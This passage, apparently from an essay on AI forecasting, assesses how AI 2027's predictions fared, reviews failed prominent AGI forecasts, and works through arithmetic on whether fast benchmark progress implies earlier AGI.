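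Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of one predicted curve and 66% of the pace of another. There are two curves because the graph originally published contained an error.

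The result also depends on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by subject gives 58–66%, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 they put the pace at roughly 70–90%. New data explains some of the increase, but they had also stopped counting some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable.

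Revenue has since risen further above the story's forecast. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, by Todd's figures.

AI 2027 was most wrong about public concern over AI, which has grown much less than Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected. In the story, China merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this has not happened. The leading American companies also have weaker security than OpenBrain, the story's leading company. The story was more accurate about AI agents. In 2025 they were impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and most useful to programmers, much as it described.

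To turn a pace into a date, divide the story's timetable by it. Programming is automated 21 months after publication and superintelligence arrives after about 33. At 65%, these become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

| Pace | Programming automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
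| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Even the slowest row gives a date decades earlier than LEAP's experts expect. But the calculation assumes that the pace so far will continue through the part of the scenario where AI takes over AI research, which events in 2025 could not test. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moved the dates in their version of the last row to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

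### Forecasts that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent public predictions about AI, and its record looks very different from Todd's. By September 2026, four of the five predictions it had settled had failed. The one that succeeded was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

The oldest failed forecast is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people "should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists." The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The ledger uses employment to grade the forecast, although Hinton predicted performance. But his advice was about careers, and anyone who took it would have missed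 out on a profession that is still short of staff.

Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The ledger lists both as misses, along with Altman's forecast about AI agents. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a longer-range prediction that Amodei made in Davos in 2025, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

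Forecasts of AGI itself have been wrong for much longer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do."

Until everyone agrees that AGI has arrived, every settled forecast of it will have been too early. A forecast of AGI by 1985 fails when 1985 ends, but a forecast for 2060 can only be shown to be too late if AGI comes first. This would be true whether AGI was two years away or two hundred, so the failed forecasts don't show that people always predict AGI too soon.

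Five predictions chosen because they stood out are also a poor sample of what company leaders expect. Todd's rule of thumb judges the leaders more favorably, holding that something they predict in six months will take six to 18. Nobody has tested the rule on longer forecasts, but if Hassabis's two to three years also took one to three times as long, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, somewhere between 2028 and 2035.

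### Does early progress on tests mean early AGI?

One argument for expecting AGI sooner than forecast is that most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. Their AGI dates come from the same expectations, so those dates are probably too late.

The second step is the weak one. Epoch AI compared two groups of AI Digest's 421 forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the questions for 2025, with those who expected it later very slightly ahead. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off if they think the tests measure little of what AGI needs. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with Lifland mainly on this point.

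How much a forecaster should change their estimate depends on how much more likely the scores were if AGI is close than if it is distant. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. If the scores were three times as likely with AGI close, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 4, or 23%. Erdil could reasonably make the smaller change. A LEAP panelist who gave a late date because they thought AI was bad at mathematics should make at least the larger one.

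The tests are also not separate surprises. A model that does well on one usually does well on the others, since the same improvements raise all of them. If forecasters' errors on five tests have an average correlation of 0.8, the five are worth about as much as

5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but five underestimates in a row are clearly much less impressive when one good training method caused them all.

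The questions were also not a random sample. People write forecasting questions about tests that a computer can mark, and nobody has an equally convenient score for managing a department or calming an angry customer.

Most of the graders have a stake in the result. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own story, and the AI Futures Project also helped Epoch AI write up the 2025 survey. They have all reported embarrassing errors, which counts in their favor, but an outsider might have picked different questions or averaged them differently. The 2022 tournament is better evidence in this respect because its organizers fixed the questions years before anyone knew the answers.

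People who think tests exaggerate AI's progress usually point to its lack of effect on GDP. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expect AGI early predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. Yet customers are paying far more for AI than almost anyone expected. This spending can be too small to show up in GDP, because $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of the US economy. If revenue quadrupled each year from there, it would reach $1.6 trillion in two years, or about 5%, which economists would easily detect. Small economic effects today are therefore weak evidence about AI's effects in 2029.

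Mathematics provides the strongest reason to take the tests seriously. Todd had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, but the gap closed within months. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most skeptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He is impatient with people who now say this was never a reliable sign. Anyone who did name it in advance should now expect AGI sooner than they had. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so the same gap may not close as fast in law or management.

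Any rough correction of LEAP's AGI forecast for past errors depends on whether AGI is more like FrontierMath or GDP. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to need about five years to nearly complete FrontierMath, but it took 13 months, between four and five times as fast. LEAP's experts in effect expect AGI around 2057, 31 years after the survey. If they are wrong by the same factor, it will arrive about seven years after the survey, around 2033. If AGI is more like GDP, which forecasters got right, the date stays at 2057. Correcting *AI 2027* for its own record moves its dates later, from 2027 to 2028 or 2029. These corrections bring the two forecasts closer, but still leave them at least four years apart, and possibly nearly thirty.
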